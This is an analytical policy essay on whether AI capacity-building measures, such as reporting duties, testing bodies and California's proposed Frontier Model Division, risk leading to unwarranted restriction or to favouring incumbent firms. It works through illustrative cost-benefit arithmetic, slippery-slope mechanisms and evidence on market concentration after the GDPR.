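# The foothold objection to "no-regret" AI capacity building

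## What is "no-regret" capacity building, and what does the objection deny?

In AI policy, capacity building means giving a government the information, staff and procedures to understand and respond to AI, without yet restricting it. Many of its supporters fear that future AI systems will endanger public safety. They often add that their proposals make sense even to people who do not share this fear, because knowledge and trained staff are cheap and useful anyway. If that is right, capacity building is a "no-regret" measure, meaning it is worth its cost even if the danger never arrives.

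The foothold objection denies this. The name is a convenient label for a view that people express in different ways. They argue that creating a new institution changes what governments do later. In their view, once an AI office exists, unwarranted restriction of AI becomes more likely, or the office comes to protect the largest companies from competition. Either harm would be in addition to the money spent on the office.

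### Three measures and four legal instruments

Most of the dispute is about frontier models, which are general-purpose AI models at or near the highest current level of capability. Three kinds of measure are relevant.

A reporting duty is a legal obligation on AI developers to give government or the public information about models, tests or incidents. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) requires frontier developers to publish their policies on catastrophic risks.

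An evaluation body is an organisation that tests AI models for dangerous capabilities or weak safeguards. The United States has one in its Commerce Department, which has been named AISI (from 2023), CAISI (from June 2025) and CAISSI (since autumn 2026). It is called "the US testing centre" here, whatever its name at the time.

A licensing-ready agency would have the staff, data and procedures to run licensing (a rule that forbids anyone to develop or release a model without government permission) but no power to require licences. The nearest example is a proposal from August 2026, *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, by Fist and Khan of the Institute for Progress, a think tank. They asked Congress to give the US testing centre at least $84 million a year. They also want the centre to write down, in advance, thresholds of unacceptable risk from AI systems that automate AI research.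 If a system crossed one, officials would consider steering companies' resources away from that research. The proposal would not create a licence, but much of the preparation would be the same.

Lawyers classify AI regulation by instrument. In *AI Regulation Has Its Own Alignment Problem*, Guha, Lawrence and colleagues (2024) distinguish disclosure, registration, auditing and licensing, and describe how each can turn into heavier regulation.

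| Instrument | What it involves | Related measure | How it can harden |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disclosure | Developers give information to the public | Reporting duty | Extreme compliance costs work like a licence or a ban |
| Registration | Developers give information to the government, generally before they may act | Reporting duty | US pesticide "registration" depends on official approval after a cost-benefit analysis |
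| Auditing | An auditor checks a system against its maker's claims, or against rules and standards | Evaluation body | Compulsory training or accreditation of auditors resembles licensing |
| Licensing | The government permits, after review, what the law otherwise prohibits | Licensing-ready agency, which lacks this power | Onerous conditions amount to a partial ban |

The last column partly supports the objection, since a statute's label does not determine how heavy a duty it imposes. Most of the registration proposals that Guha and colleagues examined would also have banned the use of unregistered models. But the four instruments carry different risks. In a preprint of their article, Guha and colleagues favour adverse-event reporting but warn against creating a "super-agency" for AI. One can accept the foothold objection to a large new agency without accepting it against a duty to report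 accidents.

### The case put to doubters

*Radical Optionality*, by Winter and Bullock (2026), two researchers at the Institute for Law & AI, is the main statement of the case for building capacity first. They want governments to avoid overregulation in the short term while acquiring the ability to regulate well, in case the need becomes clear. They focus on transformative AI, which they define as AI that brings about a transition at least comparable to the agricultural or industrial revolution.

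Much of Winter and Bullock's programme is meant to be carried out now. It starts with transparency and reporting duties, followed by audits. Whistleblowers would get legal protection, and the US testing centre would get a basis in statute, more money and a wider mandate. Governments would hire AI experts faster and pay them more, and would publish voluntary standards for guarding models against theft. Winter and Bullock also want agencies, rather than legislatures, to define which models the law covers. Their example is SB 1047, a 2024 Californian bill that covered only models costing over $100 million to train. Within months, the Chinese company DeepSeek had apparently spent under $6 million on the final training run of the base model behind its leading system. The governor had already vetoed the bill, but changing a threshold of that kind in a statute would have required a new act.

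For now, they oppose restrictions such as a licensing regime modelled on drug approval, a ban on AI research and a moratorium on data centres. Substantive rules may become necessary if transformative AI is imminent and grave risks are appearing. They deliberately leave expanded emergency powers off their list, because a government could use such powers against its opponents.

The argument rests on four assumptions. The first is deliberately weak so that doubters can accept it, requiring only a real possibility of transformative AI within ten years. The others are that nobody knows what such systems will be able to do or how best to govern them, that a technology with large military uses will need some government oversight, and that competent institutions take years to build. Waiting for certainty would therefore mean starting too late. On this account, taxpayers bear the cost and innovation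 is hardly affected. Winter and Bullock give the example of a reporting rule that the Commerce Department proposed under President Biden and later abandoned. They estimate that it would have required about five companies to send one email each every few months.

In a shorter piece that July, Bullock (2026) openly tries to persuade only readers who allow a small chance that advanced AI is more than hype. That is a narrower appeal than "no regrets" suggests, which matters for the arithmetic below.

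Some doubters have agreed. Asterisk's *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology* (November 2025) is a joint essay by forecasters who thought superintelligence possible within a decade and two researchers who expected change at the pace of electricity or the internet. Both groups wanted developers to be open about their safety measures, independent auditors to examine models regularly, and governments to build technical expertise. CFG's *AI preparedness robust policy options for Europe* selected twenty policies because each performed well in all five of its scenarios for AI.

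This agreement is evidence that capacity building appeals to people with different forecasts, but it is weak evidence against the foothold objection. The doubters in the *Asterisk* essay doubt that AI will advance quickly, while the objection comes from doubts about government, and a person can hold either doubt without the other. Dean Ball, the policy analyst who was lead writer of the Trump administration's AI Action Plan, takes superintelligence seriously, and his account of regulators' incentives supports the objection. Yet in an interview with Wiblin recorded in September 2025, he favoured "robust" interventions that we are unlikely to regret. He argued that many steps against catastrophe also make products more reliable and address present harms, such as teenage suicides in which AI played a part.

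### The objection in premises

Winter and Bullock state the restriction worry themselves before they answer it. Agencies with more capacity for dramatic action may take dramatic action more often, perhaps too early or unwisely; give regulators a hammer and they may hallucinate nails. Bullock describes this as how the plan might look from a libertarian perspective. Set out in steps, and widened to include the protection of large companies, the argument runs:

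1. An institution that collects reports, tests models or prepares for licensing acquires staff, data, procedures and people with an interest in its future.
2. These make it more likely than it would otherwise have been that government will later restrict AI or protect the largest companies.
3. Some of that additional restriction or protection is unwarranted, in that it costs more than the harm it prevents.
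4. The expected cost of the unwarranted part is greater than the institution's net benefit in a world where the danger never arrives.
5. The institution is therefore not a no-regret measure.

The fourth premise is about how large the risk is, so someone can accept that agencies tend to grow and still reject the conclusion. A useful office might be worth a small tendency towards bad rules. But showing that abuse is unlikely does not by itself answer the objection, because an unlikely event can do enough harm to matter.

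The second premise joins two claims that need separate evidence. The first is that the institution will lead to later restrictions through mission creep, as reports turn into conditions, tests turn into permissions, and a body created for one purpose takes on others. The second is that it will favour incumbents. It could do this without ever blocking a model, either because its paperwork costs a start-up proportionally more than a large company, or because large companies steer the regulator towards their own interests, which is regulatory capture. Either claim can be true without the other. An agency that stopped the most capable models would restrict the largest developers first, while one that approved every model, but slowly and after much paperwork, might benefit them.

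On restriction, Winter and Bullock reply that reporting duties, testing and better hiring are not major powers prone to abuse, and that elected politicians can provide oversight. They admit that they cannot rule out abuse. But their list of harmless measures omits flexible definitions, which they also recommend. An agency that decides which models count as "frontier" decides who the duties apply to, and can extend them to others without a vote in the legislature. Winter and Bullock acknowledge this democratic drawback elsewhere in the essay and would limit the delegated authority to contain it.

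Two more passages in the essay support the objection. In the first, Winter and Bullock warn that regulatory regimes are "stickier" than people expect, so a government that commits early finds it hard to change course. They use this to argue against premature rules, but the foothold objection applies the same reasoning to premature institutions, and it is not obvious why only rules would be sticky. In the second, they tell readers who favour much stricter regulation to support these measures anyway, while continuing to campaign for more. This is sensible coalition politics, but it means that part of the coalition would welcome the outcome the objector fears and could press a better-equipped agency for it. None of this shows that restriction would follow, or that it would be unwarranted if it did.

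Guha and colleagues support the incumbency branch of the objection. They expect disclosure duties to favour well-resourced companies and onerous registration to concentrate development in large organisations, and they regard licensing as especially open to capture. Fist and Khan share the concern, and their test for a good policy rules out any new regulatory apparatus that is likely to be misused, for instance by concentrating power in a few companies. Some in the industry support capacity building. In the newsletter *Import AI 456*, Clark (2026), a co-founder of the AI developer Anthropic, endorses every recommendation in *Radical Optionality*, and OpenAI has proposed a larger role for the US testing centre. This support is hard to interpret, because a company would take these positions if it wanted sound oversight or if it expected to bear the burden more easily than its rivals.

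### The arithmetic

A little algebra shows how much the word "no-regret" claims. Let u be the benefit of an institution that does not depend on any danger, such as fewer faulty products or better-informed lawmaking. Let c be its direct cost, including what companies spend on compliance. R is the cost to society of an unwarranted restriction, and h the added risk of restriction: the probability of unwarranted restriction with the institution minus the probability without it. All the sums cover the same period. The measure is no-regret only if

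u − c − hR ≥ 0.

The term h includes only the difference the institution makes. If the chance of a bad AI law is 20% without a testing body and 21% with one, then h is 1%, and the original 20% doesn't count against the body. For simplicity, R can also stand for the cost of shielding incumbents, with h as the added probability of that outcome. Extra compliance costs for small firms from the first day belong in c.

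The following figures are illustrative and estimate nothing. Suppose that u is $30 million, c is $10 million and R is $10 billion. The institution yields a net $20 million before any foothold effect. Dividing that by R gives the break-even value of h:

h = (u − c) / R = $20 million / $10 billion = 0.2%.

If the institution raises the chance of unwarranted restriction by more than one in five hundred, it fails the test. This threshold depends on R, for which nobody has a good figure. It is 2% if R is $1 billion and 0.02% if R is $100 billion. The benefit is also uncertain. Guha and colleagues cite a study of clinical trials in which almost 55% of the sample had broken federal reporting rules, while officials held back from imposing penalties. Reports that nobody files or checks contribute little to u. In a world without danger, a body with the $84 million a year that Fist and Khan propose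 would need annual benefits above that sum to justify any added risk of unwarranted restriction.

Now let the danger in. Suppose there is a 1% chance of a danger in which capacity would be worth $100 billion. That adds $1 billion to the expected benefit, and the condition becomes

u − c + pV − hR ≥ 0,

where p is the probability of the danger and V the value of capacity if it comes. The break-even value of h rises to $1.02 billion / $10 billion, or 10.2%, which is 51 times as high as before.

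If someone puts h at 1%, the institution has an expected foothold cost of $100 million in a world without danger, against a net benefit of $20 million. That is a loss of $80 million, so "no-regret" is false. But the same person should favour building it if the probability of danger is just 0.08%, because 0.08% of $100 billion covers the loss. "No-regret" is a much stronger claim than "worthwhile on balance", so refuting it doesn't show that the institution isn't worthwhile on balance.

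Most of the argument in *Radical Optionality* is of the second kind. Winter and Bullock call their proposals "win-win", but they also say that the policies would mostly be redundant if AI progress stalled, which suggests that u is modest. They would accept a 95% chance of wasting the money for a 5% chance of improving the outcome of the most important invention in history. This argument depends almost entirely on pV. It can still hold with a foothold effect of several per cent, but it offers little to a legislator who agreed to the measure only because there was said to be nothing to lose. Fist and Khan use the more modest term "low-regret", and ask that a policy have low costs or clear benefits even if the risk they have in mind proves unlikely.

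But anyone who makes V very large because they expect AI to transform the world should expect R to grow too, since restricting a transformative technology gives up more. If unwarranted restriction would cost $1 trillion, the break-even with the danger included drops from 10.2% to about 0.1%. Winter and Bullock cannot consistently dismiss this, because they doubt that the potential risks of transformative AI outweigh its potential benefits and believe that overregulation of nuclear power has probably caused hundreds of thousands of deaths through air pollution.

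The added risk h may also be negative. If an unprepared government would regulate more harshly once alarmed, as Winter and Bullock suggest, building capacity lowers the chance of bad restriction, and the term −hR becomes a benefit.

People who take the objection seriously but still want to build capacity tend to propose safeguards, which change terms in the formula. A sunset clause ends a law or body on a set date unless the legislature renews it. It is meant to reduce h by giving the institution less time to expand, and it limits c because the spending stops. If it also covers the body's rules, it reduces R too. A narrow mandate confines a body to listed tasks, such as receiving reports or testing models. It is meant to reduce h by keeping the body from going from collecting information to imposing restrictions, but it may also reduce u and V, since a body that may do less is less useful.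 Independence is meant to reduce the part of h that comes from pressure by politicians or by the companies under oversight. Winter and Bullock's own safeguard, supervision by Congress and the White House or by the European Parliament, works against independence because it gives politicians more influence over the body. In the illustrative case without danger, any of these safeguards would have to reduce h to 0.2% or less; halving it from 1% would still leave the institution $30 million short.

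## How could an office that only receives reports come to restrict AI?

Dean Ball gave a detailed account of how this could happen in *The Political Economy of AI Regulation* (2024), an essay in his newsletter *Hyperdimensional*. California's legislature was then debating SB 1047, a bill to make developers of the most expensive AI models guard against catastrophic harm. The bill would have created a Frontier Model Division to receive the developers' reports. Ball used the Division as his example, but he meant the argument to cover any body that regulates AI models rather than how people use them. He suspected that such a body would almost certainly end up blocking or hindering many beneficial uses of AI, however well legislators wrote the law.

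### From filing cabinet to lawsuit

Ball assumes that over ten to twenty years, and perhaps sooner, AI will threaten the economic interests of established, politically influential groups such as doctors, lawyers and teachers. Ball also assumes that regulators respond to pressure from these groups, whether direct or through politicians.

Ball then asks the reader to imagine working at the Division. If criminals were using AI to make bioweapons or shut down water plants, the FBI and the state's Attorney General would do much of the work. Without such a disaster, the staff would have even less to do, because their official job is to receive and file safety certificates. But employees of a new agency want to prove its value and their own, so Ball expects them to look for something to police, whether or not there is an obvious risk.

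In his story, parents start teaching their children at home with AI, or choose private schools that use AI to cut fees. Public schools lose pupils and may have to dismiss staff. Teachers' unions are among the most powerful political groups in California, so politicians treat this as an emergency. The tutoring probably runs on the same frontier models that the Division oversees, since large general models tend to outperform specialised ones. Legislators and unions want to know whether the models are biased, whether they follow the state curriculum, and what happens if a child asks how to make a bomb. The Division has no authority over these questions, but it joins the discussions because it has the expertise and its budget may depend on being helpful.

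The staff now reread the certificates on file. Safety practices change quickly and experts disagree about them, so officials can easily find that a company's assurances fall short. They or the Attorney General send a stern letter, then perhaps a subpoena, and finally sue. Whatever the court decides, grateful legislators may give the Division more staff and wider authority in the next session, even if nobody involved started out wanting to restrict AI.

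### What the Division could have done

The 3 July version of the California Legislature's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act* (2024) required the Division to review developers' yearly certifications, publish anonymised incident reports and advise the Attorney General on possible violations. The Division also had to write guidance on safety and audits, draft model jury instructions, and describe which AI events might justify a state of emergency. These duties make it less likely that the Division would be idle. They also make it an imperfect example of an office that only receives reports, because several of them bring its staff close to enforcement.

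The Division would also have helped decide which models the law covered. At first, the bill applied to models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations at a cost above $100 million. It also applied to any version of such a model that someone had fine-tuned (trained further on new data) with at least 3 × 10^25 operations. From 2027 the Division would have set both compute thresholds by regulation and updated them every year. Ball noticed that the $100 million minimum didn't apply to fine-tuned models, so he thought the Division could lower their compute threshold at will, perhaps until it covered almost any model used in education or legal services.

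He was right about the gap. In *SB 1047* (2024), an analysis for a June hearing, staff of the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection assured readers that the bill affected only models costing over $100 million, and that only new legislation could change this. That was wrong for fine-tuned models, as the definition summarised in the same document shows. But "at will" is too strong, because the Division's regulations had to reflect technical developments, scientific literature and widely accepted standards, and had to apply to the models with the greatest risk of causing critical harm. The committee called this discretion "considerably constrained". Officials would have struggled to justify a special threshold for teaching software on those grounds.

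But they could have lowered the general threshold far for honest safety reasons. The committee cited leaked figures suggesting that OpenAI trained GPT-4 on about 13 trillion tokens (words or parts of words). According to OpenAI, a model's behaviour begins to change after fine-tuning on 50 to 100 examples, or roughly 200,000 tokens, 65 million times fewer. The committee doubted that the original developer could guarantee a model's safety up to such a high fine-tuning threshold. A regulator who followed this reasoning might have extended the rules to many small companies without any pressure from a union.

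The California Legislature's draft of 5 June required developers to "implement all covered guidance", including the Division's own, so the Division could have created new duties by publishing advice. By July, developers only had to "consider" the guidance.

The Division was to be funded by fees on developers. The newsletter From the New World attacked it in 2024 as a fee-funded agency of unelected officials who could change standards as they pleased. Fees do remove one restraint on an agency's growth, because taxpayers don't pay for it. The July text limited the fees to the reasonable costs of administration, but those costs rise as an office does more. But the Division could spend the money only after the Legislature appropriated it, which limited its independence from politicians and gave them the control over its budget that Ball worries about.

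Legislators removed the Division in August. *All Eyes on Sacramento* (Kohler 2024) reports that the final bill gave oversight and enforcement to the Attorney General, created a nine-member board, and left the existing Government Operations Agency to update the compute thresholds. It also set a minimum cost of $10 million for fine-tuned models, which closed the gap that Ball had found. From the New World said that the Division had disappeared in name only. This is partly right, since most of its functions moved elsewhere and one became stricter. The *SB 1047 August 15 Author Amendments Overview* notes that the Division's guidance for auditors had not been mandatory, whereas the final bill provided for binding audit rules.

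Zvi Mowshowitz, a writer on AI who supported the bill, replied to Ball's objection after these amendments. He agreed that regulators sometimes look for things to regulate, but thought the point largely moot now that the Division was gone. Nobody could lower the dollar minimums without a new law, so changes to the compute thresholds could exempt models from the bill but not extend it to cheaper ones. Developers had to take reasonable care, but they did not have to follow the board's safety guidance.

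This is a good defence of the final bill, but a less useful defence of capacity building, because it relies partly on having abolished the office. Mowshowitz himself thought that government badly needed people who understood frontier models. The Division would have employed some, so meeting the objection meant giving up part of that capacity.

Governor Newsom vetoed the bill on 29 September 2024. Senator Wiener, who wrote it, called the veto a setback for everyone who believes in oversight of massive corporations in *Senator Wiener Responds to Governor Newsom Vetoing Landmark AI Bill*. Because of the veto, the Division never operated, so Ball's account of it remains a prediction.

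### Would the staff look for work?

A standard economic model of agencies that seek to grow comes from William Niskanen's *Bureaucracy and Representative Government* (1971). Niskanen assumed that the heads of government bureaus want larger budgets because pay, reputation and power tend to rise with them. A bureau knows its own costs better than the legislature does, and usually has no competitor. It can therefore propose a programme and its budget as a single package, which the legislature must accept or reject as a whole.

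Suppose that the legislature values Q units of a bureau's service at aQ − bQ², and that each unit costs c. The best quantity is the one at which the last unit is worth exactly what it costs:

Q = (a − c) / 2b.

The bureau will instead expand until the total value only just covers the total cost, so that aQ − bQ² = cQ. This gives

Q = (a − c) / b,

which is twice as much. (The bureau stops earlier if the legislature reaches a point where it places no value on further units.)

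For an AI office, the units of output might be reviews, guidance documents or investigations. Niskanen's model supports Ball's claim that the staff would want more of them, though Niskanen later accepted that officials may care less about the total budget than about the part they can spend freely. More importantly, more output need not mean more restriction, since an AI office could grow by testing models for companies that want the service or by training staff in other departments. The model explains why an office would look for work, but Ball needs his second assumption, about outside pressure, to explain why it would choose work that obstructs AI.

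### Would outside groups use the office?

A teachers' union that wants to stop AI schooling can already lobby the legislature and the education authorities. The Division adds to the risk of restriction only if it gives the union an option that those bodies don't. It might, because a dispute over a model's safety certificate wouldn't need a vote in the legislature and could affect every product built on the model.

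The R Street Institute, a think tank that favours limited government, described a similar danger in *The Problem with AI Licensing & an "FDA for Algorithms"*, written after senators and witnesses discussed licensing at a Senate hearing in May 2023. It warned that formal audits would give opponents of AI several veto points. It also argued that auditing an algorithm is unlike auditing accounts, because an algorithm involves trade-offs between values such as privacy, security and accuracy, which cannot be ranked scientifically. This supports the step in Ball's story where officials reread the certificates, because a motivated official can usually find something inadequate if adequacy is a matter of judgement.

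R Street's main argument against a new agency is that, although AI has a common technical core, judging its risks in transport or policing takes knowledge that existing agencies already have. It also argues that an agency responsible for every use of AI would become a "shadow legislator" for the whole economy and be at high risk of regulatory capture. These are arguments against licensing and a general AI regulator, so they apply to a reporting office only if it is likely to grow into one. The argument about expertise also counts partly against Ball. Politicians might consult the Division because it understood AI models, but they would have a good reason to ask someone else about schools, which it would know little about.

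SB 1047 would have put further obstacles in the way. Under the California Legislature's July text, the Division could advise the Attorney General but could not sue. A biased history lesson would fall far short of "critical harm", which meant mass casualties, at least $500 million in damage from certain causes such as cyberattacks on infrastructure, or other grave harms of comparable severity. A court could order a shutdown only if the model had already harmed people or property or posed an imminent risk to public safety. Fines were easier to impose, and a first violation could cost up to 10% of the computing cost of training the model, or $10 million if that cost was $100 million. Ball's scenario would therefore be more likely to lead to legal expense and delay than to a ban. Companies might also quietly withdraw a product to avoid a dispute, which would be a real restriction but hard to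 observe.

Lobbying can also push an agency towards inaction. Kohler reports that Google, Meta, OpenAI and several trade associations campaigned against SB 1047. Anthropic, which the bill would also have covered, asked for the Division's removal and later gave the amended bill measured support. The companies therefore helped to remove the body that would have supervised them. An office that survived would face the same companies, and might decide that leaving them alone was the safest way to protect its budget. Guha and colleagues cite breaches of clinical-trial reporting rules that went unpunished, which shows that officials can leave such duties unenforced. Ball gives good reasons to expect pressure on an AI office, but not to expect that it will mostly favour restriction.

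But even an unlikely chain of events can matter to a no-regret claim. Suppose five things have to happen: no catastrophe comes, a powerful group feels threatened, it turns to the AI office, the staff go along, and the companies or courts give way. If each has a 30% chance once the previous ones have happened, the probability of the whole chain is 0.3⁵, or about 0.24%, just above the break-even value of 0.2% in the earlier example without danger. With ten such groups, the probability is a little over 2%. These figures are illustrative, and they overstate h because they include restrictions that the groups would have won elsewhere. A restriction on AI in one state's schools might also cost much less than the $10 billion assumed in that example, which would raise the break-even value.

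### Inheritance by a stricter government

A reporting system can also become dangerous without its staff seeking work or giving in to pressure. Mehta (2026) proposes in *Macro-Prudential AI Governance* that AI companies and outside researchers send reports about the companies' internal systems to a government coordinator. The reports would cover dangerous capabilities, security breaches and signs that humans are losing control. In Mehta's illustration, the Commerce Department's export-control bureau receives them and the US testing centre handles the technical evaluation. The system would start as a voluntary pilot and later become a legal requirement.

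Although Mehta supports the scheme, he warns that a "hostile mandatory regime" could inherit it without changing its structure. The reporting forms and contacts would already be in place. A government could use them to monitor companies' capabilities, force companies to cooperate with intelligence services, demand backdoors or punish companies that had fallen out of favour. Some of these abuses are not restrictions on AI, so h understates the harm an inherited system could do.

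This argument is harder to dismiss than Ball's, which depends on a longer chain of steps, because it needs only a change of government or policy. But Mehta's evidence comes from a change in the opposite direction. He notes that the Trump administration revoked President Biden's executive order on AI, and that the US testing centre shifted towards standards and innovation in 2025. The new government inherited a safety body and made it less likely to support regulation. Mehta also anticipates the criticism that his proposed host agency is unwilling to enforce anything. The episode shows that founders cannot control what their successors do with an institution, but not that successors will usually be stricter.

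Mehta's proposed safeguards include legal limits on how officials may use the reports, an oversight board, judicial review and sunset clauses. A legislature that wanted a harsher regime could repeal the legal limits, and a new government could appoint its allies to the board. Mehta also proposes collecting less data, which is a stronger safeguard because nobody can misuse records that were never made. The reports would leave out model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model), user data and commercially sensitive details, though a later government could still add questions to the form.

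### Supporters who plan a second stage

Some early supporters of capacity building openly described it as preparation for possible stricter rules. In *Frontier AI Regulation*, Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues (2023) listed three building blocks: safety standards, registration and reporting, and ways to make companies comply. They thought governments could immediately encourage standards and consider more reporting. Licensing might follow for the riskiest activities if there was evidence of possible large-scale harm and other approaches seemed inadequate. They said licensing the models of 2023 could be excessive, but noted that voluntary certification helps build the organisations that stricter approaches would need.

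*Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress* (Bengio, Hinton and colleagues, 2024; preprint 2023) was more direct. It said that governments must be prepared to license the development of exceptionally capable systems and to halt it if worrying capabilities appeared, and that they "should build these capacities now."

An opponent of licensing can reasonably treat these papers as evidence that part of the coalition sees reporting as a first step. Winter and Bullock's appeal to advocates of stricter rules is consistent with this. *Frontier AI Regulation* also lists Fist, who co-wrote the low-regret recommendations of 2026, among its 24 authors, although being listed did not imply agreement with every claim in the paper.

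But both papers make the second stage, licensing, depend on danger. If licensing comes only when it is needed, it is warranted and adds nothing to h. Anderljung and colleagues also warn that premature rules can become hard to change and that regulation can strengthen incumbents. But they argue that a regulator without enough expertise is easier to capture, which is a reason to build capacity.

People still disagree about who should decide that the danger has arrived. Bengio and colleagues want strict requirements to take effect automatically when AI reaches certain milestones, and to relax if progress slows. This would leave less to the ambitions of officials. But someone would still have to define the milestones and run the tests, which involves the same kind of discretion as setting the Division's compute thresholds. Bengio and colleagues also point out that tests can reveal a dangerous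 capability but cannot reliably rule one out, so they recommend large safety margins. Larger margins mean that the requirements will sometimes apply to systems that are not dangerous. An AI safety advocate may find this acceptable, but these restrictions would be unwarranted even if nobody had done anything improper.

### Which slippery slopes apply?

The law professor Eugene Volokh classified processes of this kind in *The Mechanisms of the Slippery Slope* (2003). For him, a slippery slope exists when a first decision, which someone might welcome, materially increases the chance that others will later make a second decision which that person opposes. The added risk of restriction, h, measures the same thing for AI institutions. Several of his mechanisms could apply to a reporting office:

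| Volokh's mechanism | How it could work here | How well it fits |
|---|---|---|
| Cost-lowering | Existing staff, data and definitions make licensing cheaper to introduce | Well, especially for a licensing-ready agency |
| Enforcement need | Companies ignore reporting duties, so legislators add inspections and penalties | Well, for reporting duties |
| Small-change tolerance | Officials lower a threshold in steps too small to provoke opposition | Well for fine-tuned models in the July text of SB 1047, but not after the $10 million minimum |
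| Political power | Officials and auditors gain an interest in further rules and lobby for them | Better for compulsory audits than for a small reporting office |
| Political momentum | A first law makes its supporters look strong and attracts allies | Well, where supporters already plan a second stage |
| Attitude-altering | People conclude from the law that frontier models must be dangerous | Possibly, but news about AI may matter far more |

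Volokh also describes slopes that run through court precedents, which matter less here because filing a report creates none.

The simplest mechanism is cost-lowering, in which one step makes a later one cheaper. Volokh's example is gun registration, which makes later confiscation cheaper because the police know where the guns are. Similarly, a legislator might think that an AI reporting office is worth $30 million and would cost $50 million, and that adding licensing would bring a further $55 million in benefits for another $50 million. She would vote against the office alone, and also against the office and licensing together, which are worth $85 million and cost $100 million. But if her colleagues create the office anyway, its $50 million is spent, and she will vote for licensing because it now offers $55 million in benefits for $50 million. Her vote can then pass licensing, which would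 have failed if the legislature had considered it together with the office.

This shows how a useful-looking first step can change later votes without anyone changing their mind. It doesn't show that the second step is a mistake, because by this legislator's estimate, licensing is worth its remaining cost once the office exists. The restriction is unwarranted only if she overestimated the benefits or ignored burdens on others, such as delayed products.

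### What would count against the mechanism?

Ball's argument is hard to test because it can explain too much. If an idle office expands, its staff were looking for work, and if a busy one expands, its workload gave it an excuse. A horizon of ten to twenty years also makes it easy to say that the expansion has yet to come. The following observations would count against him:

- Several years pass without a disaster, and the office's staff, budget and powers do not grow faster than the work its statute requires.
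- The office raises its thresholds when older kinds of model turn out to be harmless. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection foresaw this possibility, and thought that testing models of 10^26 operations might make no sense five years later.
- Groups that lose business to AI take their complaints to legislatures and other regulators, and the AI office stays out of the dispute.
- Officials challenge a company's certificate only after an incident or new technical evidence, and only over the hazards named in the statute.
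- Places with a reporting office restrict AI no more than politically similar places without one.

The last would be the most informative, because it bears directly on h. It is also the hardest to establish, since legislatures that create AI offices probably favor regulation more to begin with, and a simple comparison would attribute some of the effect of that preference to the office. Timing can mislead too. If governments expand in crises, as the economic historian Robert Higgs argued, a restriction that follows a disaster is weak evidence about the effect of an existing office. One commenter on Ball's essay even expected the difference to run the other way. The commenter shared Ball's concerns, but thought that after a scandal, politicians without an agency would pass a new law that was broader and worse.

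## Do reporting and testing duties favour the largest companies?

The incumbency branch of the foothold objection rests on compliance costs, which are largely fixed and so burden small companies most, and on the influence of large companies over the officials who write tests and standards.

The worry about influence is older than AI. In a 1971 article, the economist George Stigler argued that industries, as a rule, acquire their own regulation and that it mainly serves them. An essay in ProMarket (2021) traces part of his reasoning to another economist, Mancur Olson. A few producers each have a lot to gain from a favourable rule, so they pay lobbyists, finance campaigns and hire former politicians. Consumers are numerous, scattered and poorly informed, so they rarely organise against them. Stigler's article became the standard text on regulatory capture, although he never used that phrase,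 as Carrigan and Coglianese point out in *George J. Stigler, "The Theory of Economic Regulation"*.

Sam Peltzman, another economist, later defended a less absolute version. According to Conversable Economist's *Peltzman on Stigler on Regulation* (2022), he accepted that a rule may improve health or safety on balance and still reduce competition. Proving a new drug safe and effective is so expensive that established firms manage it far better than small ones. After the Dodd-Frank banking reforms of 2010, high compliance costs drove many smaller American banks out of the market.

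Reporting and testing duties can favour the largest companies even if nobody lobbies for that result. Wei, Ezell and colleagues (2024), in *How Do AI Companies "Fine-Tune" Policy?*, a study by researchers at RAND and Harvard, count a policy as capture only if it harms the public interest and results from industry influence. By that definition, the burden of fixed costs is not capture. The distinction matters in practice because a regulator that no company can influence may still demand paperwork that only large companies can afford.

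### A fixed cost at two sizes of company

Suppose a reporting and testing duty costs every developer $2 million a year in legal advice and engineers' time. All figures in this example are illustrative.

| | Start-up | Large developer |
|---|---|---|
| Yearly revenue | $20 million | $10 billion |
| Other costs | $18.5 million | $9 billion |
| Profit without the duty | $1.5 million | $1 billion |
| The duty as a share of revenue | 10% | 0.02% |
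| Result with the duty | Loss of $0.5 million | Profit of $998 million |

The duty hardly affects the large developer, but the founders of the start-up would expect a loss and never launch it. If the duty cost $50,000 instead, they would expect a profit of $1.45 million and go ahead. They would give up only if it cost more than $1.5 million, so the damage to competition depends on the duty's cost and small companies' profit margins.

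This damage is easy to miss, because a company that never opens has no compliance bill. Suppose that customers would have gained $3.5 million a year more from the start-up's product than from the next best one, and that none of its profit would have come at the expense of rivals. Society then loses $5 million a year without the start-up, and this loss belongs in c, the direct cost. In the earlier example without danger, the institution had a net benefit of $20 million before any foothold effect, which the loss of four such start-ups would cancel.

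The start-up in this example adapts or sells AI models. A company that trains a frontier model has much larger costs, and $2 million is 0.2% of a $1 billion training run. For this reason, one expert whom Wei and colleagues interviewed thought that worries about regulatory barriers to entry didn't apply at that scale.

Guha and colleagues expect disclosure and registration to favour well-resourced companies, but they are less worried about incident reports. In *The AI Regulatory Alignment Problem* (2023), a brief summarising their longer article, they think a system for reporting harmful incidents would need relatively few technical and institutional resources.

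### What happened after Europe's privacy law

The best measurements of this kind of effect come from studies of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the European Union's privacy law, which took effect on 25 May 2018. It limits how companies may use personal data and allows fines of up to €20 million or 4% of a company's worldwide revenue, whichever is higher.

In *Privacy & market concentration*, Johnson, Shriver and Goldberg (2022) studied the companies that supply websites with services such as advertising, hosting and audience measurement. They selected the 2,000 most popular sites in each EU country, the United States and Canada, plus the 2,000 most popular worldwide, for a total of more than 27,000 sites after removing duplicates. Between May and December 2018, they opened each home page 14 times with an automated browser that appeared to be in France, and recorded which suppliers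 it contacted.

One week after the law took effect, the average site used 12.4 suppliers instead of 14.5, a fall of about 15%. To see who had lost business, Johnson and colleagues used the Herfindahl–Hirschman index, a standard measure of market concentration:

HHI = s₁² + s₂² + s₃² + …

where each s is one supplier's percentage share of the market. A monopoly scores 10,000. If every supplier lost 15% of its customers, the shares and the index would stay the same. In fact the index rose by 17%, from 146 to 171, because sites were more likely to keep the large suppliers. In advertising it rose by 25%. When a site had used both Google's advertising platform and a competitor, and then dropped one of the two, it kept Google 98.9% of the time. Leaving out Google and Facebook, concentration fell slightly, so these two companies account for the whole increase.

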